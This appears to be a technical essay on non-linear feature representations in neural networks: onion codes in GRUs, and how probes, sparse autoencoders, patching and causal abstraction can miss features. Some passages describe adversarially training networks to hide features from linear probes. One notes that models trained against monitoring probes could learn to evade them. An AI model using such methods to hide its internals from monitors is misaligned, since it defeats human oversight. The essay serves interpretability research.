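One entrant trained an MLP of the same general design to predict the eight features, with three neurons reserved for a special code but no penalty on linear directions. A linear probe on the corresponding layer found "country" with an AUC above 0.999, so training on this task alone does not seem to hide the feature.

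The puzzle network also loses its linear copy of "country" at the layer's ReLU. Just before the ReLU, a linear probe can still detect the feature well, but nearly all of the linear signal is in 53 neurons whose values are negative for almost every text, and the ReLU sets those values to zero. The distance code remains in the other 11 neurons. One layer later, a linear probe can detect "country" again, because neurons there respond when an activation moves outwards past lines in different directions, and their sum approximates the distance from the centre.

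The entrant who traced this suspected that the network had been trained adversarially. In a common version of adversarial training, a linear probe learns to find "country" in the chosen layer while the earlier layers receive the reverse of its training signal, which pushes them to make the probe fail. Other entrants used this technique when given the task of building a weirder network. One let a network learn its own two-dimensional code while a linear adversary was trained to read it. The network placed the texts that mention a country in two clusters, with the other texts between them. On these two dimensions, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.52 and a non-linear probe had 0.97.

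Making a feature unreadable along any direction in a whole layer was harder. One entrant placed "country" on nested spherical shells and penalised linear readability in several ways, but a linear probe still reached an AUC of 0.57. Others tried to put "sentiment" on a ring in a layer shared with the remaining features. The ring formed, but a linear probe on the full layer was still 93 per cent accurate, and a stronger adversary ruined the layer for the other features.

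Saving space is unlikely to be the reason for the non-linear encoding in the puzzle's network, although one entrant concluded from it that networks use such encodings for that purpose. Eight features fit easily into 64 neurons, and even the 11 neurons that remain active are enough to give each feature its own direction. A better test of the idea would use a network that is short of space and that nobody pushed away from linear codes.

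### Recurrent networks that repeat a sequence

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, studied such a network. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps everything it remembers in a single vector, the hidden state $h$. They used a type called a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which updates the state by

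$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the candidate new content. For each dimension, the gate $z_t$ has a value between 0 and 1 that determines how much $u_t$ replaces the old content.

The network reads up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, then a marker, and must then repeat the tokens in order, receiving each of its outputs as the next input. All its information about the sequence must fit into its state at the end of the reading phase. Csordás and colleagues trained five networks at each size, from 48 to 1,024 dimensions, and even the smallest repeated 95 per cent of test sequences perfectly.

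The researchers first expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace of the hidden state. To test this, they learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then replaced the dimensions for some positions with those from another sequence and checked whether the network's output switched to the other sequence's tokens at exactly those positions. This worked in large networks but failed completely in small ones. They next tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens, which explained the medium-sized networks but not the two smallest sizes.

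The gates' behavior suggested another explanation. In a network with 1,024 dimensions, different gates close sharply at different positions, so each token ends up in its own channels, whereas in a network with 64 dimensions, all the gates close gradually and together, so each token enters the state at a smaller scale than the one before.

### How an onion representation works

Csordás and colleagues call this code an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. They also built a toy version, in which each token has one vector and every position shrinks it by a factor of 0.4. The sequence (a, b, a) becomes

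$$h = a + 0.4\,b + 0.16\,a = 1.16\,a + 0.4\,b.$$

If the vectors for a and b are perpendicular, then a is stronger, so the network outputs a. It receives that output as its next input and subtracts $a$ from the state, which leaves $0.4b + 0.16a$. Now b is stronger, so the network outputs b. Subtracting $0.4b$ leaves only $0.16a$, and the network outputs the last token, a. The method works for any shrinking factor below one half, because the combined weight of all later tokens is then less than the weight of the current one. With a factor of 0.4, their combined weight is at most $0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + \dots \approx 0.67$ of the current token's weight.

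It is easy to show that no linear probe can reliably find out from this code whether the second token is b. Let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the scores that the probe gives to the two token vectors. The probe has to score (a, b) above (a, a), which requires $w_a + 0.4w_b > 1.4w_a$, and so $w_b > w_a$. But it also has to score (a, b) above (b, a), which requires $w_a + 0.4w_b > w_b + 0.4w_a$, and so $w_a > w_b$. The contradiction does not depend on the number of dimensions or on which vectors the tokens have. (The probe might still beat guessing, and it can find the *first* token perfectly if the token vectors are perpendicular.)

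To test for onion representations in the trained GRUs, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector for each token and a scale for each position and dimension. They then replaced a token by adding the difference between the new and old token vectors, multiplied by the scale for its position. They also trained several probes to read the whole sequence from the state. All figures below are percentages averaged over five networks.

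| Hidden dimensions | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's accuracy on the task | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Edit: one subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Edit: one subspace per pair of tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Edit: onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |
| Linear probe | 1 | 1 | 31 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Small neural network as probe | 2 | 4 | 55 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
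| Onion probe | 92 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At 64 dimensions, the onion edit worked 87 per cent of the time, while the edit for pairs worked 1 per cent. Holding fixed the learned parameters that vary the scale with position reduced the onion edit's success to 21 per cent.

Unlike in the BlueDot puzzle, an ordinary non-linear probe fails here almost as badly as a linear one. The onion probe succeeds because it decodes one token, subtracts it and repeats, as the network does. A researcher who tried only a linear probe and a standard neural network on the small GRUs would probably have concluded that most of the sequence was missing from the state.

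The onion tools also work on the largest networks, which store each position in a separate subspace, so their success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion representation. Csordás and colleagues think the tools work there because the gates of large networks also close in order, which a set of shrinking scales can imitate. The evidence for onion representations in the small networks is that the onion tools succeed, the linear tools fail, and the gates close gradually.

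### What is non-linear about an onion

Csordás and colleagues present their result as a counterexample to the "every" version of the linear representation hypothesis. But their test for separate subspaces is narrower than that claim, because it assigns each rotated dimension to only one position and so would miss features stored in superposition.

The ideal onion is also a sum of fixed vectors. Token b in position 2 always contributes $0.4b$, whatever the other tokens are. If each pairing of a token with a position counts as a feature, the code satisfies the sum claim from the first section exactly, and the onion edit relies on this when it swaps one term for another. But "b in position 1" and "b in position 2" have parallel vectors that differ only in length, so these features can't be read out linearly even though they are stored linearly. Adding dimensions wouldn't help unless the network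 also changed the vectors.

This makes the onion a milder challenge to the hypothesis than the puzzle's encoding of "country", whose contribution depends on the other features. But the onion is not linear in Olah's revised sense either, because a longer vector for b means an earlier position, not a more intense feature. The onion is also harder to probe, since the standard non-linear probe fails too.

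### Why the small networks choose this code

Csordás and colleagues attribute the onion representation to a shortage of dimensions. Giving each of 30 tokens a separate direction in each of nine positions would require 270 directions (they report 300), far more than the 64 available dimensions. The onion representation needs only 30 directions, used at different scales.

Their control experiment suggests that this is only part of the reason. They trained the same networks without feedback, giving them an uninformative padding token at each step while they repeated the sequence. A network that doesn't receive its own outputs has no easy way to remove what it has already produced. At 64 dimensions, these control networks solved the task perfectly, and a linear probe recovered 89 per cent of the sequences from the hidden state, compared with 1 per cent for the networks with feedback. The edit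 for pairs of tokens worked 95 per cent of the time.

So 64 dimensions are enough for a mostly linear solution, and networks learn one when the onion is unavailable. A general weakness of linear edits at that size therefore doesn't explain why they fail on small networks with feedback. The shortage of space matters more at 48 dimensions, where the control networks struggled with the task but the networks with feedback did not.

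Numerical precision limits the capacity of an onion. In the toy version, the ninth token has a scale of $0.4^8$, or about 0.0007. Just above 1, the common 16-bit number format bf16 can only represent steps of about 0.008, so adding 0.0007 to a number of that size would leave it unchanged. But Csordás and colleagues found that networks learned onions easily in this format, possibly by spreading the information over several dimensions with different scales.

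### Whether transformers could learn codes like these

The puzzle classifier includes a transformer trained on text, but the non-linear code for "country" appears in the MLP on top of it, not in the transformer itself. An earlier layer of that MLP still has a direction for "country". Still, the puzzle shows that a small stack of ReLU layers can compute, store and use a distance code, and a transformer's MLP layers could do the same.

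The linear copy would be harder to remove from a transformer, though. In the puzzle network, each layer receives only the output of the previous one, so a ReLU can delete a direction permanently. In a transformer, a direction already in the residual stream stays there unless a later layer writes its negative. Ordinary training doesn't obviously reward this cancellation, but training against a linear probe might. This matters if developers train models against the probes they use to monitor them.

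Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers can learn onion representations, since large language models also have to fit many features into relatively few dimensions, but they did not test this. As of October 2026, the onion result appears to have no published replication and no direct test in a transformer.

The closest evidence concerns how attention heads record position. A head that attends to the start token could encode a token's distance from the start in the size of its output. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that, in the heads it examined, output size correlates only weakly with position (at most 0.31 in absolute value), and position instead follows a smooth curve in two dimensions. This is evidence against those heads using magnitude to encode position, but an onion stores the identities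 of several tokens, which is a different task.

Transformers also have less need for onion representations. A GRU must pack the whole sequence into one vector, while a transformer keeps a vector for every token and can look back at any of them. An onion allows access only in a fixed order, and Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that it can't serve as a general memory. If transformers do use onions, they are more likely to do so where one position has to summarise several earlier tokens, such as the parts of a long name. Later layers could then decode the tokens one at a time, but each would probably take at least one layer, so the network's depth would limit how many tokens it could store this way.

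## What probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing detect

In the worked example of softmax inhibition, a head's output always lies along one direction, $v$. Its sign depends on which of two carriers the text contains, and its size is 0.881 without token B and 0.047 with it. When the output is large, the model predicts P or N according to the sign, and when it is small, the model predicts O. Since we know exactly what B does here, the example is a good test of the standard tools. We apply these tools at the position where the model makes its prediction, and the four combinations of carrier and B (present or absent) are again equally common.

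### Probes, averages and steering

Linear probes on the head's output can't beat an AUC of 0.5 for B, but their accuracy depends on how the researcher fits them. Logistic regression, the usual method, gives $v$ a weight of zero because any gain on texts with one carrier is lost on texts with the other. The probe then assigns B a probability of 50 per cent for every text. A probe fitted for accuracy could instead place its cut-off at 0.5 and, as with XOR, classify 75 per cent of texts correctly, which a researcher could mistake for a weak linear representation of B.

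A simpler method subtracts the average activation without the feature from the average activation with it. Here both averages are zero in expectation, but they will be slightly off in a finite sample. With 100 texts of each kind and carriers drawn at random, chance typically moves the average without B by about 0.09 along $v$, in one direction or the other. A researcher who rescales the difference to a standard length will get roughly $+v$ or $-v$ and label it as B's direction, although it is actually a good direction for the carrier. Comparing only texts with the same carrier would reveal B, but as a difference of $-0.834v$ for carrier 1 and $+0.834v$ for carrier 2.

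Steering fails for the same reason. Adding $-0.834v$ to the head's output on a text with carrier 1 has the same effect as B. On a text with carrier 2, it moves the output from $-0.881v$ to $-1.715v$ and raises N's logit from 8.8 to 17.1, so the model becomes more confident in the answer that B would have suppressed. Multiplying the output by 0.053, instead of adding a vector to it, would work for both carriers.

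One can also steer before the attention layer by adding B's own embedding to the start token. This raises the start token's score to 5 and lowers the carrier's share to 0.047, as if B were present. But researchers often add a steering vector at many positions at once. Adding this one at all the earlier positions raises every earlier token's score by 5, which leaves the shares unchanged, so the steering has no effect. A researcher could easily, but mistakenly, conclude that the model ignores B.

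### What a sparse autoencoder learns from the example

An SAE trained on this head's output can reconstruct every activation perfectly with only two dictionary directions, $+v$ and $-v$, and one active entry per text. Both entries represent carriers, and B changes only the strength of the active entry, which is weak when B is present and strong otherwise.

The sparsity penalty may remove even that. If the penalty is $\lambda$ per active entry, an entry is worth keeping only if it reduces the squared error by more than $\lambda$. The reduction is 0.776 without B and 0.0022 with it, so for any $\lambda$ between those two numbers, the best SAE leaves both entries off whenever B is present. The texts that activate the first entry all contain carrier 1. To notice B, someone would have to study the texts that contain carrier 1 but don't activate the entry.

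*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out which features each type of SAE can isolate. Each entry in a ReLU SAE, or in a JumpReLU SAE, which sets entries below a learned cut-off to zero, is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can only isolate a feature that a flat boundary separates from the rest. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest entries. This lets it isolate features that differ in angle, but it does badly when some features have more dimensions than others, because it uses the same number of entries for every activation. The paper also introduces SpaDE, an SAE that doesn't assume that flat boundaries separate features or that all features have the same number of dimensions, and reports that it found features the others missed.

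B doesn't fit either kind of boundary. On the line along $v$, the texts with B are in the middle, with texts without B on both sides. The angle doesn't help, because an activation with carrier 1 points the same way whether or not B is present. (The constants in the encoder do offer a TopK SAE a way out. With $k = 1$, an entry whose input is always 0.3 would win the competition exactly when B is present. But it would be no use for rebuilding the activation, which is sometimes $+0.047v$ and sometimes $-0.047v$, so training has no reason to produce it.)

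### Activation patching

Activation patching comes much closer to finding B. The researcher runs the model on one text, replaces a chosen activation with its value from another text, and observes how the output changes. Suppose the first text contains carrier 1 and no B. Replacing the head's output with its output from any text that contains B changes the answer from P to O. This shows that B's effect passes through the head, without any assumption about directions.

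More selective patches show how B acts. The patches in the table replace activations in a text containing carrier 1 and B with activations from a neutral token whose score and value are both zero.

| Change | Carrier's attention share | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.047 | O, 90% |
| B gets the neutral token's value | 0.047 | O, 90% |
| B gets the neutral token's score | 0.787 | P, 99% |
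| The average replaces the head's whole output | not applicable | O, 91% |

The second and third rows show that B acts only through its score. A common shortcut for finding the heads that matter for a task is to replace each head's output with its average over many texts, which is zero here. The last row shows that this changes almost nothing on texts with B, so the head looks irrelevant even though it suppresses the carriers in those texts.

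Patching also requires the researcher to suspect B beforehand and to construct pairs of texts that differ only in B. This makes it slow for generating hypotheses about suppressors, though it works well for testing them.

### Circuit traces with fixed attention

A circuit trace breaks down a single prediction into contributions from tokens and features earlier in the network. Some traces fix the attention weights at the values they had on the input text, as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment, so that the contributions add up exactly.

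For a text with carrier 1 and B, such a trace shows that the current token adds 3 to the logit of O, carrier 1 adds 0.47 to the logit of P, and B adds nothing. These contributions are correct and explain why O has a higher logit than P, but they don't explain why carrier 1 adds 0.47 instead of 8.81. Deleting B from the text raises the probability of P to 99.7 per cent, even though deleting it from the trace leaves the other contributions unchanged.

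The missing part is the effect of B's score on the head's output $h$:

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial s_B} = A_B\,(v_B - h)$$

Fixing the shares makes this derivative zero. If they can vary and $v_B$ is zero, the derivative equals $-A_B h$, so raising B's score shrinks the output.

Unfreezing the attention and using this derivative would give the right sign but underestimate the effect, because B already has 95 per cent of the attention and small changes in its score make little difference. The derivative predicts that lowering B's score from 5 to 0 would raise P's logit by 2.2, but the true increase is 7.4.

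### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added their explanations of attention patterns to Anthropic's circuit traces. The explanations rely on interactions between features, and the formula for the attention score shows why pairs of features are the natural unit. If the vector at the current position is a sum of features $q_m$, and the vector at an earlier position is a sum of features $k_n$, the score splits into one term for each pair:

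$$s_{ij} = \Big(\sum_m q_m\Big)^{\!\top} W_Q^\top W_K \Big(\sum_n k_n\Big) = \sum_{m,n} q_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, k_n$$

In the example, B's score of 5 comes from the current token and B together, so an explanation of the head's attention would include B. A trace with fixed attention leaves B out.

However, explaining the carrier's score would not reveal the suppression. The carrier scores 2 with or without B, so its feature pairs are the same in both cases. Its share is $e^2/Z$, and B changes only $Z$. To find out why the carrier contributes so little, a researcher has to look at the other tokens' scores and work out what the head would have copied without those tokens. Pairwise attribution provides the numbers, but comparing the tokens is a separate step.

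Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, also look for the low-dimensional features that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores into contributions from identified features and measures how much of each score they leave unexplained. This remainder is worth checking because Jermyn and colleagues earlier tried to rebuild attention scores from simple feature pairs and left much of the attention pattern unexplained. Splitting a score this way also assumes that the vector at each position is a sum of features. If the suppressor were stored in the size of a vector, as B is after the attention layer, it would have no term of its own.

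### What sparse autoencoders leave behind

SAEs trained on real models never reconstruct activations perfectly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the errors of published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using about 247,000 activations. For each SAE, they fitted the linear map that best predicts the error $x - \hat{x}$ from the activation $x$. They called the predicted part the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error.

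The linear maps explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the errors. The explained part probably includes linear features that the SAE hasn't learned yet, since a linear map can recover any such feature that a probe can read. Larger SAEs with the same number of active entries had less linear error. In the middle layers that the paper focuses on, however, the nonlinear error stayed about constant as the SAEs grew, which suggests that scaling alone may not remove it.

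Engels and colleagues then tested whether the linear and nonlinear error differ by training a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the one trained on linear error, and its entries scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. A slower, more thorough encoder reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but had almost no effect on the nonlinear part. When they added either part back to the original SAE's reconstruction, the language model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part, so the nonlinear error contains information the model uses.

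This information may still be represented linearly. An SAE's cut-offs make it a non-linear function, so it can make non-linear errors even on features that the model stores linearly. Engels and colleagues also found evidence for linearity. If an activation is a sum of many nearly perpendicular features, a linear map should be able to predict its squared length, and for the full activations this prediction was almost perfect.

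The size of the reconstruction error is also little help in detecting features like B. The SAE with two entries and no sparsity penalty has no error, but neither entry represents B. With the penalty described above, the error is $\pm 0.047v$ on texts with B and zero on the others. The linear map would predict only 0.3 per cent of this error, so nearly all of it would correctly count as nonlinear. But the error accounts for only 0.3 per cent of the variance in the head's output, and in a real model nobody would notice it among the other errors.

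The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in those weights. They matched the entries of one SAE to those of another and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 33,000 entries each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of their entries. Two with 131,000 entries each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. Many of the entries that appeared in only one SAE were still easy to interpret, so a single training run probably misses many meaningful features. ReLU SAEs shared more of their entries than TopK SAEs did.

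Paulo and Belrose suggest that if a model has non-linear features, different SAEs might approximate them with different sets of directions. But they attribute the differences they found between SAEs to the many local optima of the training objective, which could exist even if every feature were linear. These differences are a good reason not to treat an SAE's dictionary as a complete list of features, but they are only weak evidence about how the model stores those features.

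### Linear features that need a non-linear decoder

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses Garg and colleagues' bound to show how many more dimensions a linear decoder could need than a non-linear one to recover linearly stored features. If a model stores a million features and 100 are active at once, a non-linear decoder needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one about 20,000, leaving out constant factors. A residual stream of 4,096 dimensions would be enough for the non-linear decoder but not for the linear one.

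A probe may work on its training texts but fail when the features appear in a new combination. For example, let three features lie in a plane at $a_1 = (1, 0)$, $a_2 = (0, 1)$ and $a_3 = (-0.8, -0.6)$. Each training text contains either features 1 and 2, which gives the activation $(1, 1)$, or features 2 and 3, which gives $(-0.8, 0.4)$. A probe for feature 1 with its boundary halfway between these points detects the feature when $1.8x + 0.6y > 0.6$, which is right for every training text. But a text with features 1 and 3 has the activation $(0.2, -0.6)$ and a score of 0, so the probe misses feature 1. A decoder given the three vectors can still find it if at most two features are active and none has negative strength, because only features 1 and 3 together can then produce that activation.

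SAEs have a non-linear encoder, but in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments they also failed on new combinations of features. To find out why, the researchers replaced the encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse combination of dictionary directions separately for each activation. In synthetic data, FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly when given the true dictionary. It did not fix the failure when given the SAE's dictionary, in which many directions were badly wrong. The researchers concluded that the main difficulty is learning the right dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, FISTA with a separately learned dictionary beat TopK SAEs on all eight text-classification datasets they tested.

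However, better sparse coding would not find B. On the example, it would return the carrier and its strength, 0.881 or 0.047, as an SAE without a sparsity penalty does. A linear probe can therefore fail for at least two reasons. The model may store the feature linearly in a crowded space, or it may give the feature no direction at all.

### Methods flexible enough to find anything

A small neural network used as a probe would find B easily, but as with XOR, the probe might be computing the feature itself. Causal abstraction was meant to avoid this problem by testing interventions, but a version of it remains.

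In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm with an intermediate variable and look for that variable in the network. They train an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that converts an activation into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. They then run the network on two texts, copy those coordinates from one run into the other, convert back with $\phi^{-1}$ and let the network finish. If the network implements the algorithm, its answer should match the algorithm's after the same swap.

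In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. They assumed that the set of possible inputs is countable, that different inputs give different activations in every layer, that every layer has some activation leading to each possible answer, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.

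The map $\phi$ can carry out the algorithm itself by acting roughly as a huge lookup table. Each input has its own activation, so $\phi$ can identify the input. Swapping coordinates between two texts creates a combination that neither text had, and $\phi^{-1}$ can send this combination to any activation that produces the required answer.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, but the accompanying experiments found maps that came close. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm's variable was the order of the names. Using a reversible neural network as the map, the researchers got near-perfect results on Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to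 learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

A linear map from activations to features may miss non-linear features, but allowing any function makes success meaningless. One answer is to require the map to generalise. Sutter and colleagues found that their map failed when the test sentences used names that were not in its training data.

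*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) develops this answer. It accepts the theorem and allows that the network implements all those algorithms, but argues that not all of them explain the network's behaviour. Researchers usually want to predict what a model will do on new inputs or after more training, and a map fitted to the known cases doesn't help them do that. The paper also requires that a representation can be wrong. If a network represents two different shapes as the same, this error should explain its wrong answer.

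I think this reply is right, but it turns a yes-or-no question into a question of degree, because every map generalises to some inputs and not to others.

Keeping the map linear doesn't guarantee safety either, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show. Suppose a model stores the gender of a sentence's subject as $g$ and its grammatical number as $n$, and uses only $n$ to choose between "is" and "are". Let $g$ be $-1$ for "man" and $+1$ for "woman", and let the verb be plural when $n$ is positive. Both subjects are singular, so $n = -1$. Now take the linear map

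$$(g, n) \mapsto (u, w) = (g,\; n - g).$$

For "man", $u = -1$ and $w = 0$. Copying $u = 1$ from a sentence about a woman and converting back gives $n = w + u = 1$, so the verb becomes plural. This happens only because the map connects a direction that the model doesn't use here to one that it does, which makes gender appear to control the verb.

Such "parasite features" have been found in real models. One candidate was the carry in two-digit addition, which an interpretability benchmark had proposed as a plausible variable. A rotation couldn't align Llama 3.1 8B with this variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map could. Deleting the two dimensions identified by that map lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This suggests that the model doesn't need them for addition, although other parts of the network may have compensated.

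### Evidence that would support a non-linear representation

To support the claim that a model represents B in the size of a head's output, a researcher should first keep the probe simple. For this head, the probe need only compare $|v \cdot x|$ with a cut-off. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed accounting for a probe's flexibility by training the same probe on arbitrary labels as a control, to see how much it can memorise. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov later proposed counting the information needed to describe the probe along with its errors. Neither method sets a limit on acceptable flexibility, but a probe with one direction and one cut-off has little room to memorise.

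The texts need controls too. In an untrained head that gives every token a score of zero, adding B to a text with a start token and one carrier reduces the carrier's share from one half to one third. A probe could then detect B perfectly from the size of the output, but any other extra token would have the same effect. A fair comparison therefore replaces B with a neutral token instead of removing it. The carrier's share is then one third in both cases for the untrained head, while for the trained head it is 0.787 with the neutral token and 0.047 with B. Another control is to run the probe at several points in training, since its success should increase as the model learns to respond to B.

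The probe should also work on carriers that weren't used to choose its cut-off. If the other scores stay the same, B shrinks every carrier by the same factor, so a probe that has found B's effect should work on these carriers too, whereas one that has memorised the outputs for particular carriers probably won't.

Interventions can then show whether the model uses the size. Multiplying the head's output by 18.7 on texts with B should restore P for carrier 1 and N for carrier 2. The head also produces both edited outputs naturally, so an unnatural activation wouldn't explain the result. To test whether the size is necessary, the researcher can give every output the same size while preserving its sign. The model's response to B should then disappear, whereas Llama could still add after the supposed carry was deleted. The BlueDot entrant's experiments on "country" passed both kinds of test.

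These interventions on the output still can't distinguish "B is present" from "the carrier is weak". To show that B is the cause, the researcher can lower B's attention score, as in the experiment proposed earlier, and check whether the answer returns even for a carrier not used to fit the probe.

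## Circles and curves in large language models

Circles and curves are the structures in large language models that researchers most often cite against the view that each feature is a single direction. They occur in ordinary trained models, and interventions show that the models use some of them, but researchers disagree about whether to call them non-linear.

### Days and months

Any two unrelated features span a plane, so finding a plane in the activations doesn't show that it holds a single two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues, who found the day-of-the-week circle mentioned in the first section, therefore call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split them into two groups, $a$ and $b$, in either of two ways. The groups may be statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, as the latitude and longitude of places might be.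 Or the feature may be a mixture of two parts that are never active together, one of them with fewer dimensions, as when each breed of dog has its own direction. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible.

A continuous circle is irreducible because, under any rotation of the axes, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, and no straight line contains more than two of the points. Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues turned these two conditions into scores. The first is the smallest mutual information between the coordinates over all rotations, and the second is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band. For the days of the week in GPT-2, the scores were 0.95 bits and 47.5 per cent.

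They searched for such features with SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. An SAE that reconstructs a circle tends to learn many directions around it, and neighbouring directions have a high cosine similarity. They therefore grouped the SAE's directions by similarity, switched off every direction outside a group, and plotted what the group reconstructed. In GPT-2 they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century, and all three groups ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 when scored for irreducibility. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components, while the first corresponded to how intensely the feature was active. Since the radius grows with this intensity, the structure is closer to a cone.

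### Calculating with the circle

Engels and colleagues then gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday prompts and 143 of 144 month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 correctly. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as it would by guessing, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

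To test whether Llama and Mistral use the circle, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to a point on a circle. They then moved the point to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. In layer 8 of Mistral, the new day's answer had a logit 2.58 higher on average than the original answer's. Using the plane from the SAE worked nearly as well, with a difference of 2.01, and transferred better between layers. In layer 6, the plane gave a difference of 2.32, whereas the map fitted in layer 8 gave the two answers about equal logits.

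They also moved the point to places inside and outside the circle where no day belongs. Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

These interventions show that later layers read the day from the circle, but not that the model adds two days by rotating the circle through two sevenths of a turn. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) proposes that Llama instead looks up a number for the day or month, adds in base 10, and converts the sum back. For six months after August, for example, it would add 8 + 6 = 14, then subtract 12 to get 2, or February. This procedure is compatible with the intervention results if the circle supplies the input to the addition.

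### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it must compute how many characters the current line already contains, how wide the earlier lines were, and whether the next word fits. It predicted line breaks with high probability by the third line of prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

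When the researchers averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions were needed to capture 95 per cent of their variance. A linear probe after layer 1 predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which on its own would suggest a feature with one direction. Replacing the activation's component in the six dimensions with the average for another count changed the model's line breaks. Deleting the six dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

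A single direction would separate the counts poorly. If 150 counts were evenly spaced along a ray, the last vector would be 150 times as long as the first, and normalisation would remove most of that difference because it preserves only angles. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would separate them well but take up 150 dimensions. The curve is a compromise that uses six dimensions, with all the vectors similar in length and nearby counts differing in angle. Fitting the curve into so few dimensions also makes it ripple, so the similarity between two counts falls below zero as the gap between them grows, then rises again.

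### How attention compares two curves

A second reason for the extra dimensions is that they let an attention head compare two numbers. The model stores the width of earlier lines on another curve, at the tokens that end those lines. A simplified version with circles shows how a head can tell that the current line is nearly full. Let the current count $i$ have the vector $(\cos\omega i, \sin\omega i)$ and the line width $k$ the vector $(\cos\omega k, \sin\omega k)$, with $\omega$ small enough that the whole range fits within half a turn. If the head's QK matrix rotates one circle against the other by an angle $\omega\varepsilon$, the attention score is

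$$s = \cos\big(\omega\,(k - i - \varepsilon)\big).$$

The score is highest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width. If the model represented each number along a single direction, the score would be proportional to $ik$. For a given width, it would then keep growing with the count and would not peak as the end of the line approached.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Claude that twist the real curves in this way. One such head can't distinguish all the values, because its response can be the same on both sides of a peak. For example, one head's output was similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs is different for each value.

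The model then has to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. It stores the two quantities as curved features in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so adding their vectors preserves both. A flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't, so a later layer can read the sum linearly even though the features are curved. On real data, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

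The study also shows tokens competing for attention in a large model. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break. When the researchers inserted "@@", a marker from records of code changes, into ordinary prose, these heads also attended to the marker, and the model's line-break prediction got worse. They tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect, and strings that drew more of the heads' attention away from the previous line break tended to lower the probability of a new one more. Softmax inhibition could explain the drop, but the heads may also copy something misleading from the inserted string, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

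### Ten features or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues found the curve using a dictionary of ten million sparse features. Ten of these cover the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider at higher counts. At most counts two of the ten are active, and interpolating between neighbouring features closely reproduces the 150 averages.

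One can therefore describe the same activations as ten discrete features of varying strength or as one feature that varies along a curve. The researchers accept both descriptions and call this a duality. The discrete features had the advantage that an automated method found them. The team had first tried probing and patching but made little progress because they didn't yet know which quantities to look for. However, the discrete description turns one rotation into a long list of interactions between pairs of features, an extra burden the researchers call a "complexity tax".

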